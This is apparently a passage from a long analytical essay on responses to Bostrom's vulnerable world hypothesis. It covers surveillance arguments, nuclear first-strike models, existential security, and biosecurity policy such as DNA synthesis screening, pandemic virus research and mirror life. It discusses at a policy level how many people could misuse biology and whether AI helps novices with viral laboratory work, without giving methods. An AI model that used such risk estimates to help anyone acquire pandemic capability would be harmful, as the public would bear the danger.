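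Ćirković's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites many scholars on the morbid appeal of totalitarian movements, but the case he describes in detail is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how many would-be attackers repression has produced. Most people who hate a tyranny want to overthrow it and go on living. Ćirković himself hopes that opponents of totalitarianism will be easier to deradicalize, because their opposition probably reflects sound moral judgment. If so, fewer of them would want to destroy civilization in the first place.

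The size of the effect also depends on how good the policing is. If nobody stops the attackers, then on Bostrom's assumption about orders of magnitude, doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 people would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. If the police stop 99.99 per cent of attempts to release a pathogen that could kill billions, the same doubling raises the chance that at least one attacker succeeds from 55 to 80 per cent. A surveillance state that doubled the number of attackers would therefore need to halve the share of attempts it failed to stop to keep the risk the same.

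### Huemer's unanswered question

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, reaches a position close to Bostrom's without mentioning him. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) calls the danger from future technology an important argument against liberty that is "hard to answer". This is a notable concession because libertarians would be expected to reject surveillance outright.

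Huemer begins with the value of the future. If eight billion people live at any one time, each for 80 years, and humanity lasts another million years, 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives. He then observes that technology tends to have larger effects at lower cost, and that people can use nearly all of it to cause harm. If these trends continue, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. People are so varied that somebody will want to, and he predicts that "the next day, the species will be destroyed".

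Huemer considers three remedies. Targeted restrictions have worked so far because there are few very dangerous technologies, but he doubts that governments could anticipate every new one. Defences have the same problem, and he thinks they usually cost more than the attacks they are meant to stop. The remaining remedy is to end privacy and watch everyone closely, especially government officials. He also lists a fourth option, "A better alternative", and asks his readers to fill it in.

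One commenter on Huemer's post pointed out that states have been the best means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this didn't solve the problem of stopping dangerous individuals. Another commenter suggested making sellers of dangerous technologies liable for what their customers do, so that sellers would investigate buyers thoroughly. That could work for equipment sold by only a few firms, but not for common materials such as glass and batteries. In the forum discussion *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, a reader objected that watching everyone would create a single point of failure, run by people with bad incentives and no accountability.

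Huemer's argument compares tyranny with extinction, which makes the trade-off much more favourable to surveillance. A tyranny that halved the value of all 100 trillion future lives would be half as bad as extinction, well below the limit of 1.7. But the same tyranny would be more than 40,000 times as bad as a devastation that killed 1.2 billion people and from which civilization recovered. Bostrom set his threshold far below extinction, which makes his hypothesis easier to satisfy but surveillance harder to justify for anyone who gives great weight to the distant future.

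The conclusion has outright support, at least among Huemer's readers. Tim Reichert, commenting on *The Case for Tyranny*, argued that hunter-gatherers had no privacy and that voters should choose "radical transparency". Another reader cited *Unfit for the Future*, by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, as advocating massive surveillance along with the moral enhancement of humans.

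Huemer himself has not gone that far. According to a comment Peter Hartree added to the forum discussion in 2022, when an interviewer asked Huemer about Bostrom's hypothesis in 2021, he called it "the strongest argument for a strong state". He was interested in "distributed monitoring", an idea he had come across in the novelist Neal Stephenson's work, but wasn't ready to recommend it. Bostrom's panel of a hundred random citizens is a small step toward this because it would take some of the watching away from officials, though everyone would still have to wear a tag around their neck.

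## What did scholars of international security make of the case for global governance?

Freedom tags would not stop governments from attacking one another. Bostrom thinks that without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger domestic surveillance could as plausibly increase the danger from states as reduce it. He observes that the bloodiest wars in history depended on the modern state's ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. His remedy for the danger from states is effective global governance.

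The "safe first strike" scenario is more realistic than "easy nukes" because even submarines may not always have been safe from attack. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for a time during the Cold War, the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. He also cites a 2017 article by the security scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how better sensors, data processing and drones threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

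### Fear and free riding

A simple model shows why the technology matters. Suppose two hostile states lose nothing if neither attacks. A state that suffers a first strike loses 100, while a state that strikes first loses only 10, from fallout and a worldwide depression. If a state thinks the other will attack with probability *q*, it expects to lose 100*q* by waiting, so striking first is better once *q* passes 10 per cent. If both sides could retaliate, a state that struck first would also lose 100, and waiting would be better unless the other side was certain to attack.

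Both states in this example prefer peace, and neither would attack if it trusted the other, so inspections or a gradual improvement in relations might be enough to prevent war. Bostrom also imagines a harder case, in which a nuclear attack brings great economic gains, perhaps because new technology has made land or minerals more valuable. If striking first brought a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 10, each state would want to attack even if it were sure the other wouldn't, and reassurance would be useless. Some scholars think the declining profits of conquest have helped to keep the peace, so a technology that made conquest profitable again could be very dangerous.

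Free riding is also hard to solve with reassurance. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes it as a problem in which everyone benefits from a solution but only those who work on it bear the burden, so each waits for the others. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of ten countries. If all ten cut emissions, each gains 7. But whatever the others do, a country that cuts its own emissions is worse off by 2 than if it hadn't.

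Rivalry can also push people into gambles that nobody wants. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would have worried that Hitler might not, and could have gone ahead for that reason.

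Bostrom's answer to all of these problems is an authority that can compel states to cooperate. It could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons, then send in inspectors with whatever powers they needed or keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rearm. It could make every country pay its share of the cost of cutting emissions. Bostrom likens a state that refused to guard against a pandemic weapon, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

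Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution to "safe first strike" becomes "trivial". That is true almost by definition, since he uses "global governance" to mean a capacity to solve such problems reliably. The hard part is setting up the authority, because governments that don't trust one another enough to disarm would have to trust a new institution to disarm them.

### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

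Bostrom doubts that states could create such an authority in time if they waited for a black ball. Someone would have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The deadline could even pass before everyone sees the danger, because some governments deny it or because explaining it would reveal how to cause it.

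His main historical evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, and eliminating most of the weapons would have reduced it substantially. The world's nuclear arsenals also cost well over $10 trillion. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

This evidence is less clear than it looks. The failure to disarm was partly a disagreement about what would make people safer, since many officials wanted to keep nuclear weapons because they believed deterrence prevented war. Bostrom also notes that nuclear weapons may have saved money overall by reducing spending on conventional forces. He partly credits international treaties for the fact that only nine states have the bomb, and he counts the Montreal Protocol as a success.

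The record therefore shows that states solve some serious problems together but not others. This is enough to meet the default condition, which requires only that the world has no *reliable* way of solving them. It gives weaker support to the claim that states would probably fail when faced with a black ball, because a much greater danger might produce a much greater effort. Bostrom calls this argument "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

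### Does it have to be a world government?

Scholars of international relations disagree about what follows from the lack of an authority above states. Realists emphasize power and fear, liberals trade and institutions, and constructivists the ideas that states have about themselves and one another. Bostrom tries to stay neutral by treating anarchy as a matter of degree. A realist and a liberal can agree that the world is in his "semi-anarchic" condition even if they differ on how to leave it.

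*The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper, argues that the theories of all three schools make an eventual "world system of governance" likely, provided that humanity doesn't go extinct first. Such a system would settle disputes, promote trust and reduce competition among the great powers, and the paper concludes that it would significantly reduce the risk of extinction. If so, the world might leave part of the default condition without anyone planning it. But the system would be of little use if the black ball came first. Reducing competition is also a lower standard than Bostrom's, which requires states to cooperate even when they have very strong incentives to cheat.

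Bostrom wants a capacity for global governance strong enough to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control black-ball technologies and deal with the very worst cases of free riding. It need not make states cooperate on anything else, or even be fully legitimate. For the purposes of the hypothesis, he writes, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He adds in a footnote that a world with such a superpower would presumably already have a weak or latent form of global governance.

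He is describing what would satisfy the hypothesis, not recommending that any country try to dominate the world. An attempt could easily cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Rivals would see that they were about to lose the ability to defend themselves, and they would have a strong reason to attack first if they could do so safely.

### A single point of failure

Bostrom himself raises the main objections to a world authority. It could reduce useful competition between states, and it would be a "single point of failure" if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it. It would also be more remote from ordinary people than national governments, and so perhaps less legitimate and more prone to bureaucratic decay.

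To illustrate the danger of a single point of failure, suppose that any government has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny. A single world government would have about a 63 per cent chance of becoming one within a century. If there were a hundred separate governments instead, about 37 would still be free at the end of the century, and people elsewhere could flee to them or copy them. The real difference would be smaller, because ideologies and armies cross borders, so the fall of one government can make others more likely to fall.

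Competition between states also makes it harder for one ruler to block a good idea. Portugal turned Christopher Columbus down before Spain agreed to pay for his voyage, whereas a single emperor of Europe could have ended the project by refusing. But the voyages that followed were catastrophic for the peoples of the Americas, and competition between states makes harmful projects harder to block too.

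Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom had looked at only one side of this trade-off. He pointed out that the existing literature covers both the benefits and the problems of more governance, so anyone who extends it by looking for new benefits in the distant future should also look for "not-yet-appreciated downsides."

This is a good objection to using the paper alone to guide policy, although Bostrom also says that it isn't a policy guide. Looking only for new reasons in favour of governance will make the case for it seem stronger than it is, even if every reason is sound. Hanson isn't against governance, and suggests that the best lesson may be to prioritise improving it, so that people get more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

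### Sears and existential security

Ćirković lists two articles by security scholars among the critical discussions of Bostrom's suggestions. Both appeared in *Global Policy*, the journal that published Bostrom's paper. The earlier one is *Existential Security* (2020) by Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who wanted governments to treat man-made threats to human survival as urgent security matters.

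For Sears, to call something a security matter is to say that some valued thing needs protection from a threat to its survival. National security protects the state, and "human security", a newer idea, protects individual people. He thinks neither is adequate when the threat is to everyone, and that thinking in terms of national security could make such a threat worse. In a "safe first strike" scenario, for example, a government that cares only about its own country's survival may have a reason to attack. Sears proposes existential security instead, which takes humankind as the thing to protect.

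Sears and Bostrom agree that human destructive power has outgrown the present political order. But Sears's proposal doesn't depend on a black ball, since his list of threats already includes nuclear weapons and climate change. It starts with what governments think they are protecting, rather than with surveillance or a world government, and this makes it weaker. If a rival can destroy a country in a surprise attack, persuading that country's leaders to care about humanity won't remove the fear that makes them want to strike first.

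Sears's later work partly addresses this problem. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the EA Forum, collects the abstracts. In his doctoral dissertation, he asked why states keep failing to take extraordinary action against threats to everyone, and concluded that whether they act depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. When these powers fear one another more than the common danger, he argued, they put national security first. He named three influences on this choice: how stable the balance of power is, what powerful domestic groups want, and what political leaders believe about the threats.

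He tested the theory on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. The attempt to control atomic energy failed, although most of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported proposals such as the American Baruch Plan of 1946. The Biological Weapons Convention was more successful, since the great powers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons without a world government to force them. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. So the great powers can reach agreements in the default condition, but these may not be reliable enough for Bostrom's purposes.

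In another paper, Sears describes an "anarchy-technology dilemma" that closely resembles the vulnerable world hypothesis. He suggests that intelligent civilizations become able to destroy themselves before they build the political structures to prevent it, and that this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. The lack of such signs is weak evidence for his idea, though, because life might be rare.

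### Who would speak for humanity?

Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35. *Global Policy* published a group of articles in his memory, with an introduction by Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*. One of the articles, *Existential security* by Hobson and Corry (2023), is the other article on Ćirković's list. Hobson and Corry praise Sears for making explicit what other writers on existential risk had left vague, but they doubt that anyone can safely extend the idea of security to all of humanity.

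They mainly criticize Sears and mention Bostrom's 2019 paper only briefly. They describe it as the most dramatic sign so far of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead, which is to "pervasive planetary surveillance" and the policing of individuals everywhere before they act. They also see in it an implicit preference for order. Of the five elements of Bostrom's paper, they take up the general conclusion and leave aside the urn, the typology and the targeted safeguards.

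Their argument depends on securitization theory, which Ole Wæver and others of the "Copenhagen School" developed in the 1990s. According to this theory, calling something a security issue is a political act. A leader declares that something valuable is in mortal danger, and if the audience agrees, the leader can take measures that people would normally reject. Wæver developed the theory partly to criticize scholars who wanted to treat poverty or the environment as security issues. He thought they hadn't considered how the "us and them" thinking of national security would affect the politics of those subjects.

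Sears borrowed the theory and replaced the state with humanity, assuming the logic would stay the same. Hobson and Corry think it might not. The modern language of security developed around sovereign states, whose governments can declare an emergency. Humanity has no government, so somebody would have to declare emergencies on its behalf and decide how to respond. They fear that "a global security elite" would take on this role, working through the existing inequalities between countries and presenting its own interests as everyone's. They add that people have often used violence in the name of humanity and civilization.

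A related worry is that emergency powers might never end. Hobson and Corry define a threat as direct and close, such as an army at the border, and a risk as a set of conditions that could lead to harm later. A government can give up its emergency powers when the army withdraws, but it is much harder to say when a risk is over. Hobson and Corry credit *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, with drawing attention to how Bostrom's argument blurs the distinction between threat and risk.

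This applies well to Bostrom's general conclusion. A particular vulnerability can close, as he says, when someone invents an affordable defence. But the hypothesis covers every technology that anyone might discover, so no single defence would show that the world no longer needed a powerful authority. The targeted safeguards are easier to end, because a government can drop the rules for a laboratory technique once a good vaccine makes it harmless.

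Hobson and Corry also object to the word "humanity". They argue, again citing Cremer and Kemp, that talking about a single humanity in danger can hide how some people create far more of the danger than others and some are far more exposed to it. Sears had partly dealt with this. In another paper in the memorial post, he asked which of eight leading states could threaten all of humanity, considering nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. He named China, Russia and the United States and discussed their "differential responsibility", which shows that concern for everyone's survival is compatible with assigning unequal blame.

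Bostrom's remark about a dominant superpower supports their case against him better than anything they quote, since he accepts that one country could save civilization by means that aren't fully legitimate. They are less fair when they describe him as "advocating" exceptional measures, because he gives only a pro tanto reason for them and lists many of the dangers.

They also don't explain what else would stop two frightened governments from attacking each other. They end with questions for other scholars and don't estimate how likely a global security elite is to abuse its power. If Bostrom is right about black balls, the world might need a global authority even though both he and they would have good reason to fear it.

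### Security without a world authority

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, tries to resolve this difficulty. He applies Sears's idea to nuclear weapons and sees the American-led international order, with its dependence on deterrence, as part of the danger. He cites a war game about a conflict between China and the United States over Taiwan, which researchers in the United States ran 15 times. Three of the games ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. That toll is below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, unless famine or economic collapse followed.

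Lewis-Jones recalls that Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two of the most famous realists, came to consider some form of world government as the answer to nuclear weapons. He prefers a more modest idea, "common security", which he traces to a 1982 international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Great powers would seek security together with their rivals instead of arming against them.

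In the model of two hostile states, common security lowers *q*, the probability each assigns to an attack by the other. If *q* fell from 15 per cent to 2, both would do better to wait, even without a world authority to make them. But a crisis could push *q* back above 10 per cent within days, and if new technology made an attack profitable, trust wouldn't be enough to prevent one.

Lewis-Jones adds a reason for the failure to disarm that the model leaves out. He argues that nuclear weapons have become part of how some states see themselves, so their governments keep the weapons even when doing so endangers their own countries. Reassurance or a better argument about the survival of humanity might not change such a government's mind. He concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as in their national interest.

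## How have biosecurity writers used the argument?

Trust between governments would not stop a lone biologist who wants to start a pandemic. Biology is Bostrom's leading example of a Type-1 vulnerability, which lets individuals or small groups devastate civilization. The first danger in his abstract is do-it-yourself laboratory tools that might let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions.

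Biology suits the argument because a pathogen spreads by itself. Suppose a hundred groups each spend a year trying to make a weapon, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, they will damage about two cities. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 87 per cent. Even if police stopped nine of every ten groups, the chance would still be 18 per cent. A technique that is only "moderately easy", in Bostrom's phrase, therefore reaches his threshold, provided that such a pathogen is possible and nothing contains it after release.

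### What the paper proposes for biology

The targeted safeguards in the paper are mostly about biology:

- People. Background checks for staff in certain laboratories or on certain experiments, closer monitoring of scientists at work, better systems for whistleblowers, and licences to discourage amateur "biohacking".
- Equipment and materials. Better tracking of key items, stricter checks on customers, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers, so that people couldn't simply buy their own machines.
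- Research decisions. Funders and ethics committees would ask whether a project's findings might later help less competent bioterrorists.
- Treaties and defence. A stronger Biological Weapons Convention, higher safety standards worldwide, and more support for outbreak monitoring, public health and air filtration.

In an unusually blunt footnote, Bostrom doubts that the benefits of amateurs' work ("glow-in-the-dark house plants?") justify giving risky abilities to more unaccountable people.

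Some of these measures were already in force when he wrote. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens had to vet their staff, and he notes that such controls became more important after the anthrax attacks of 2001. He writes that countries don't coordinate their controls, so a bad actor can look for a country with lax rules. He adds that the controls concentrate on samples of microbes, when information and technology are increasingly the greater worry.

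He expects vetting to help most in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, before people outside specialist laboratories can use it. For the same reason, he warns that all the partial measures cover "only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary".

### Esvelt's parallel case

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the biosecurity argument closest to this one. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but thousands of people were likely to acquire one in the near future. He thought policy could delay or prevent this.

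Esvelt (2022) set out the case at length in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to obtain the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. Unlike the vulnerable world hypothesis, this prediction has a date and a number, so people will be able to check it by the early 2030s.

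The paper follows the same steps as the Type-1 argument. Esvelt calls people who would use a pathogen for mass killing "zealots" and distinguishes them from extremists, who want a weapon for blackmail, and from states, which have little use for a weapon that spreads slowly and kills indiscriminately. The zealots are almost exactly Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Yet Esvelt's endnotes don't cite Bostrom, and his argument doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because he says that a catastrophe is not inevitable "or even especially likely". He compares it to a large nuclear war, which governments work to prevent even though they don't expect one.

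He estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates already have the skill to make a virus by the simplest published methods, but they do not know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic. If Bostrom's guess of one undeterrable person in a million held for this group, there would be a 3 per cent chance that it contained one. If everybody on Earth had the ability, there would be 8,000 such people. So keeping the ability among specialists matters a great deal, even if nobody can reduce the share of people who would misuse it.

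The 3 per cent figure is probably too low, because people who want to attack can learn the skills or recruit someone who has them. Esvelt's main example is Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist who joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons programme. Endo shows that one person can have both the training and the intent to murder, though he never caused a pandemic.

### Should anyone look for pandemic viruses?

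Esvelt's most controversial claim is that some research meant to prevent pandemics would kill a hundred people for every person it might save. In this research, scientists collect animal viruses, test which ones might spread among people, and publish the results so that health workers can watch for them.

Esvelt's estimate is based on two rates. He says that nature holds more than a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century. Any one of them therefore has at most about a 1 per cent chance of causing a natural pandemic in a century, or roughly 0.01 per cent a year. Once researchers have publicly identified the virus, he estimates a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody will release it deliberately, which is a hundred times higher. The comparison holds even if identifying the virus would prevent every natural outbreak of it.

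So the result depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent figure. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, the research would save about as many people as it killed. Esvelt calls 1 per cent conservative, but he supports it mainly with the cases of Endo and Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who wrote about the power of biotechnology but killed with letter bombs. Two cases are too few to establish a yearly rate, though they make it hard to be confident that the rate is a hundred times lower.

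He proposes a "pandemic test-ban treaty", modelled on the ban on nuclear tests, that would forbid the handful of experiments that can show a virus could cause a pandemic. He also wants research institutions to carry insurance against disasters that kill ten million people or more. An insurer would have to estimate a project's risk before setting a premium, so the laboratory would pay for a danger it can now ignore.

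Bostrom has less faith in secrecy, which he calls "at best a stopgap measure", because someone else can make the same discovery. He adds that attempts to hold back some results on bird flu may have drawn more attention to them. Esvelt replies, in effect, that a stopgap is what the world needs while it builds defences. He also argues that secrecy might work better here than elsewhere, because anyone can fake data about a virus, so nobody will believe a terrorist group that claims to have found one. The treaty would therefore only have to restrain reputable scientists, whose results people trust.

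Esvelt had practised this restraint himself. In 2013 he thought of using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build a "gene drive", which spreads an engineered trait through a wild species over many generations. He told nobody until he was confident that the technology favoured defence, because a gene drive is slow, easy to detect and can be overwritten. He and his colleagues published their first experiment only after showing that the overwriting worked. He had in effect examined the ball from the urn before showing it to anyone, but this depended on one careful person having the idea first.

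### Watching viruses instead of people

The rest of Esvelt's programme is meant for when secrecy fails. Laboratories would continuously sequence the genetic material in sewage and in waste water and air filters from airports and aircraft. They would look for anything growing exponentially, so they would not need to know in advance what to search for. He estimates that this would cost a couple of billion dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the price of the Panopticon.

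An early warning is useful only if people can act on it, and he thinks vaccines would arrive too late, especially if an attacker released several viruses at several airports. He wants governments to stockpile comfortable, reliable respirators for the workers who provide food, water, power, health care and policing, about one person in seven. He estimates the cost at less than $300 per person. If that means per worker, equipping all such workers worldwide would cost about $340 billion. He would also fit buildings with lamps whose short-wavelength ultraviolet light kills germs in the air and appears to be harmless to people, though he says this still needs proof.

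These defences illustrate Nielsen's point that the danger of a microbe depends partly on its surroundings. Esvelt notes that the 1918 influenza virus would be unlikely to cause a pandemic today, because most people have some immunity to its relatives. Respirators and lamps would make many other viruses similarly unlikely to cause pandemics, so the same viruses would no longer be black balls.

Esvelt concludes that civilization could become "virtually immune" to the catastrophic misuse of biology. If he is right, the strongest example of a Type-1 vulnerability has a solution that doesn't require anyone to wear a freedom tag. Bostrom could accept this and still say that the next black ball might come from another field. His argument for general surveillance would then lose its most persuasive example and rest on dangers that are harder to name. But Esvelt's defences don't exist yet on the scale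 he describes, and a pathogen that attacked crops or spread through animals could do great harm even if every essential worker had a respirator.

### How easy has biology become?

Robin Hanson complained in 2018 that nobody had shown him data on the growing power of small groups. Esvelt provides some for biology, citing a study by Jackson and colleagues of how fast new techniques spread. A typical advance from a leading laboratory took one year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and people with moderate skills, and 12 or 13 years to reach high-school students. The price of gene-length synthetic DNA also fell by a factor of a thousand in the two decades after 2002.

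These figures measure the spread of useful techniques and the price of one ingredient, not the ability to cause harm. Biologists often rely on tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice rather than from written methods. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy regards synthetic biology as the most salient current danger, but says it is unclear how far a person could get without tacit knowledge.

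Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial reported in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI language models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. In the first group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the second. More than nine in ten people in each group failed, so laboratory work was still a barrier for beginners.

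The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is too few to settle much. On a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI having nearly doubled the success rate, made no difference, or lowered it. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what effect newer ones would have.

The low success rate is less reassuring for a team like the one in Bostrom's "moderately easy" scenario. If five novices each had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. A team with more time might do better. But people with a common plan tend to make the same mistakes, so their chances may not be independent, and completing the tasks in a trial falls far short of making a weapon. The trial also has little bearing on Esvelt's main worry, people who already have the training.

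### Who borrowed from whom?

Biosecurity papers that use the vulnerable world hypothesis are hard to find. An article on gene editing in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* is an exception, though it misstates Bostrom's conclusion. More often, biosecurity writers reached similar ideas earlier or by another route.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie described the central danger before Bostrom circulated his draft. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), they estimated the risk of human extinction from biological weapons, partly from historical data. They warned that their figures left out the main source of future risk, technology that could "radically democratize" the ability to do harm. They also argued that uncertainty should not reassure anyone, because being unsure of an extremely low estimate usually raises the expected risk: the probability has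 much more room to be above the estimate than below it.

Biosecurity writers certainly influenced Bostrom. He supports his claim about the growing importance of information with *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), by Gregory Lewis, Millett and colleagues. Bostrom had introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that comes from spreading true information. He also thanks Lewis, Snyder-Beattie and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby for help with the paper. Three years later Esvelt thanked Lewis and Snyder-Beattie too, and cited Millett and Snyder-Beattie's article. The same few people had been discussing these problems for years, so the resemblance between the two arguments is not pure coincidence, but it isn't evidence that one came from the other.

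Writers have also used differential technological development separately from the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned it into a principle for governments and funders. They argued that these bodies should consider how technologies affect one another instead of judging each one separately. Low-emission energy, for example, reduces the harm from older technology by replacing it. The co-authors include Bostrom's former colleagues Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg. But Bostrom first stated the principle in 2002, so a writer can adopt it without accepting anything new in his 2019 paper.

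### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening of DNA orders has progressed further than the other safeguards. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Esvelt reported in 2022 that members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, did this voluntarily and supplied about 80 per cent of the world market. The group dates from 2009 and the US government's first screening guidance from 2010, so the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which came later, inspired neither.

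Screening DNA orders costs money, partly because experts have to review orders that the software flags by mistake. A company that skips screening can charge less, and a country that requires it puts its own companies at a disadvantage. This is a small version of the free-rider problem that Bostrom would have a global authority solve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) proposes making screening automatic and free. The system, SecureDNA, encrypts orders so that customers don't have to reveal their research. Esvelt co-founded the foundation behind it.

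SecureDNA also works with benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Bostrom would rather people couldn't simply buy them. Esvelt would allow them if they worked only with a secure connection to a screening system. He estimates that universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. If attacks fell in the same proportion, a yearly risk of 1 per cent would become 0.01 per cent, and the chance of an attack within a century would fall from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

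Both Esvelt and the SecureDNA paper base their legal case on the Biological Weapons Convention. Article IV obliges the Convention's members to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the acquisition of biological weapons, which may already require them to make companies screen. The paper adds a political argument that almost reverses Bostrom's. A deliberate pandemic would very probably lead to "draconian restrictions" on biology, so scientists who value their freedom should want screening now.

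Governments have moved slowly:

- United States. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for a screening requirement, this time with enforcement.
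- United Kingdom. The government published screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but made it voluntary.
- European Union. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place legal duties on companies selling synthetic DNA of concern. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

None of these measures depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis. The table compares some of Bostrom's suggestions with their nearest counterparts.

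| Bostrom's suggestion | Nearest counterpart | Relation to his paper |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on laboratory staff | US vetting of people who handle dangerous pathogens | Older, and he describes it |
| Checks on customers | Voluntary screening by the industry consortium | Older |
| DNA from a few monitored providers | Esvelt's universal screening, including benchtop machines | Similar, but less restrictive |
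| A stronger Biological Weapons Convention | Esvelt's pandemic test-ban treaty | Similar, but a separate and narrower treaty |
| Outbreak monitoring and air filtration | Esvelt's sequencing network and germicidal lamps | Similar, but more ambitious |

### Mirror life

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues, 38 scientists in all, warned of something close to a black ball in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in *Science* about mirror bacteria. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in every known organism use the left-handed form of their building blocks, and DNA uses the right-handed form of its sugar. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that its natural predators might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through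 much of the living world.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought this was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They said research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine, could continue. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

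The article's argument rested on immunology and ecology and did not depend on Bostrom's urn. A mirror bacterium would still fit his categories well. An accidental escape would resemble a Type-0 disaster, in which well-meaning scientists misjudge a hidden risk, and a deliberate release would be Type-1. The scientists' response, though, was the kind of selective restraint that Bostrom recommends for laser isotope separation, and they did not ask for worldwide surveillance or a stronger global authority.

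Mirror life is also the best evidence so far for Ćirković's hope that researchers can identify a black ball and leave it in the urn. Researchers foresaw the danger years ahead from what they knew about ordinary bacteria, and they could describe it publicly without giving anyone a usable method. Few laboratories had the skill or money to continue the work, and several of the people best placed to do it joined the warning. A halt is much easier in those conditions than with a technique that 30,000 people can already carry out.

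A voluntary halt may not last, however. If making a synthetic cell becomes routine, making a mirror cell will become easier too, and funders who refuse to support the work can't stop somebody who doesn't need a grant. The scientists have gained perhaps ten years in which governments could turn the recommendation into law and biologists could look for defences. Bostrom's case for stronger powers would apply to mirror life only if those years passed and a small group could then make the organism in secret.

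## How has the argument been used in writing about AI?

Writers on AI have found the vulnerable world hypothesis useful for describing how AI could help more people make dangerous technologies, although Bostrom says little about AI in the paper itself. For example, the biologists who called for a halt to mirror life have some time, because few laboratories are close to making a mirror bacterium. An AI that could do those laboratories' work for anyone who asked would take away much of that time.

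Bostrom's most direct remark about AI is in an endnote, where he suggests that a race to build superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people, could be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

Even a developer that cared only about everyone's survival might launch too early. Suppose its system has a 10 per cent chance of causing devastation if it launches now, and a 1 per cent chance if it spends another year on safety. A careless rival will have a system with a 20 per cent risk ready in six months, and will give up only if someone else launches first. If the developer waits, the risk is 20 per cent, so launching now halves it. An agreement to wait could reduce it to 1 per cent.

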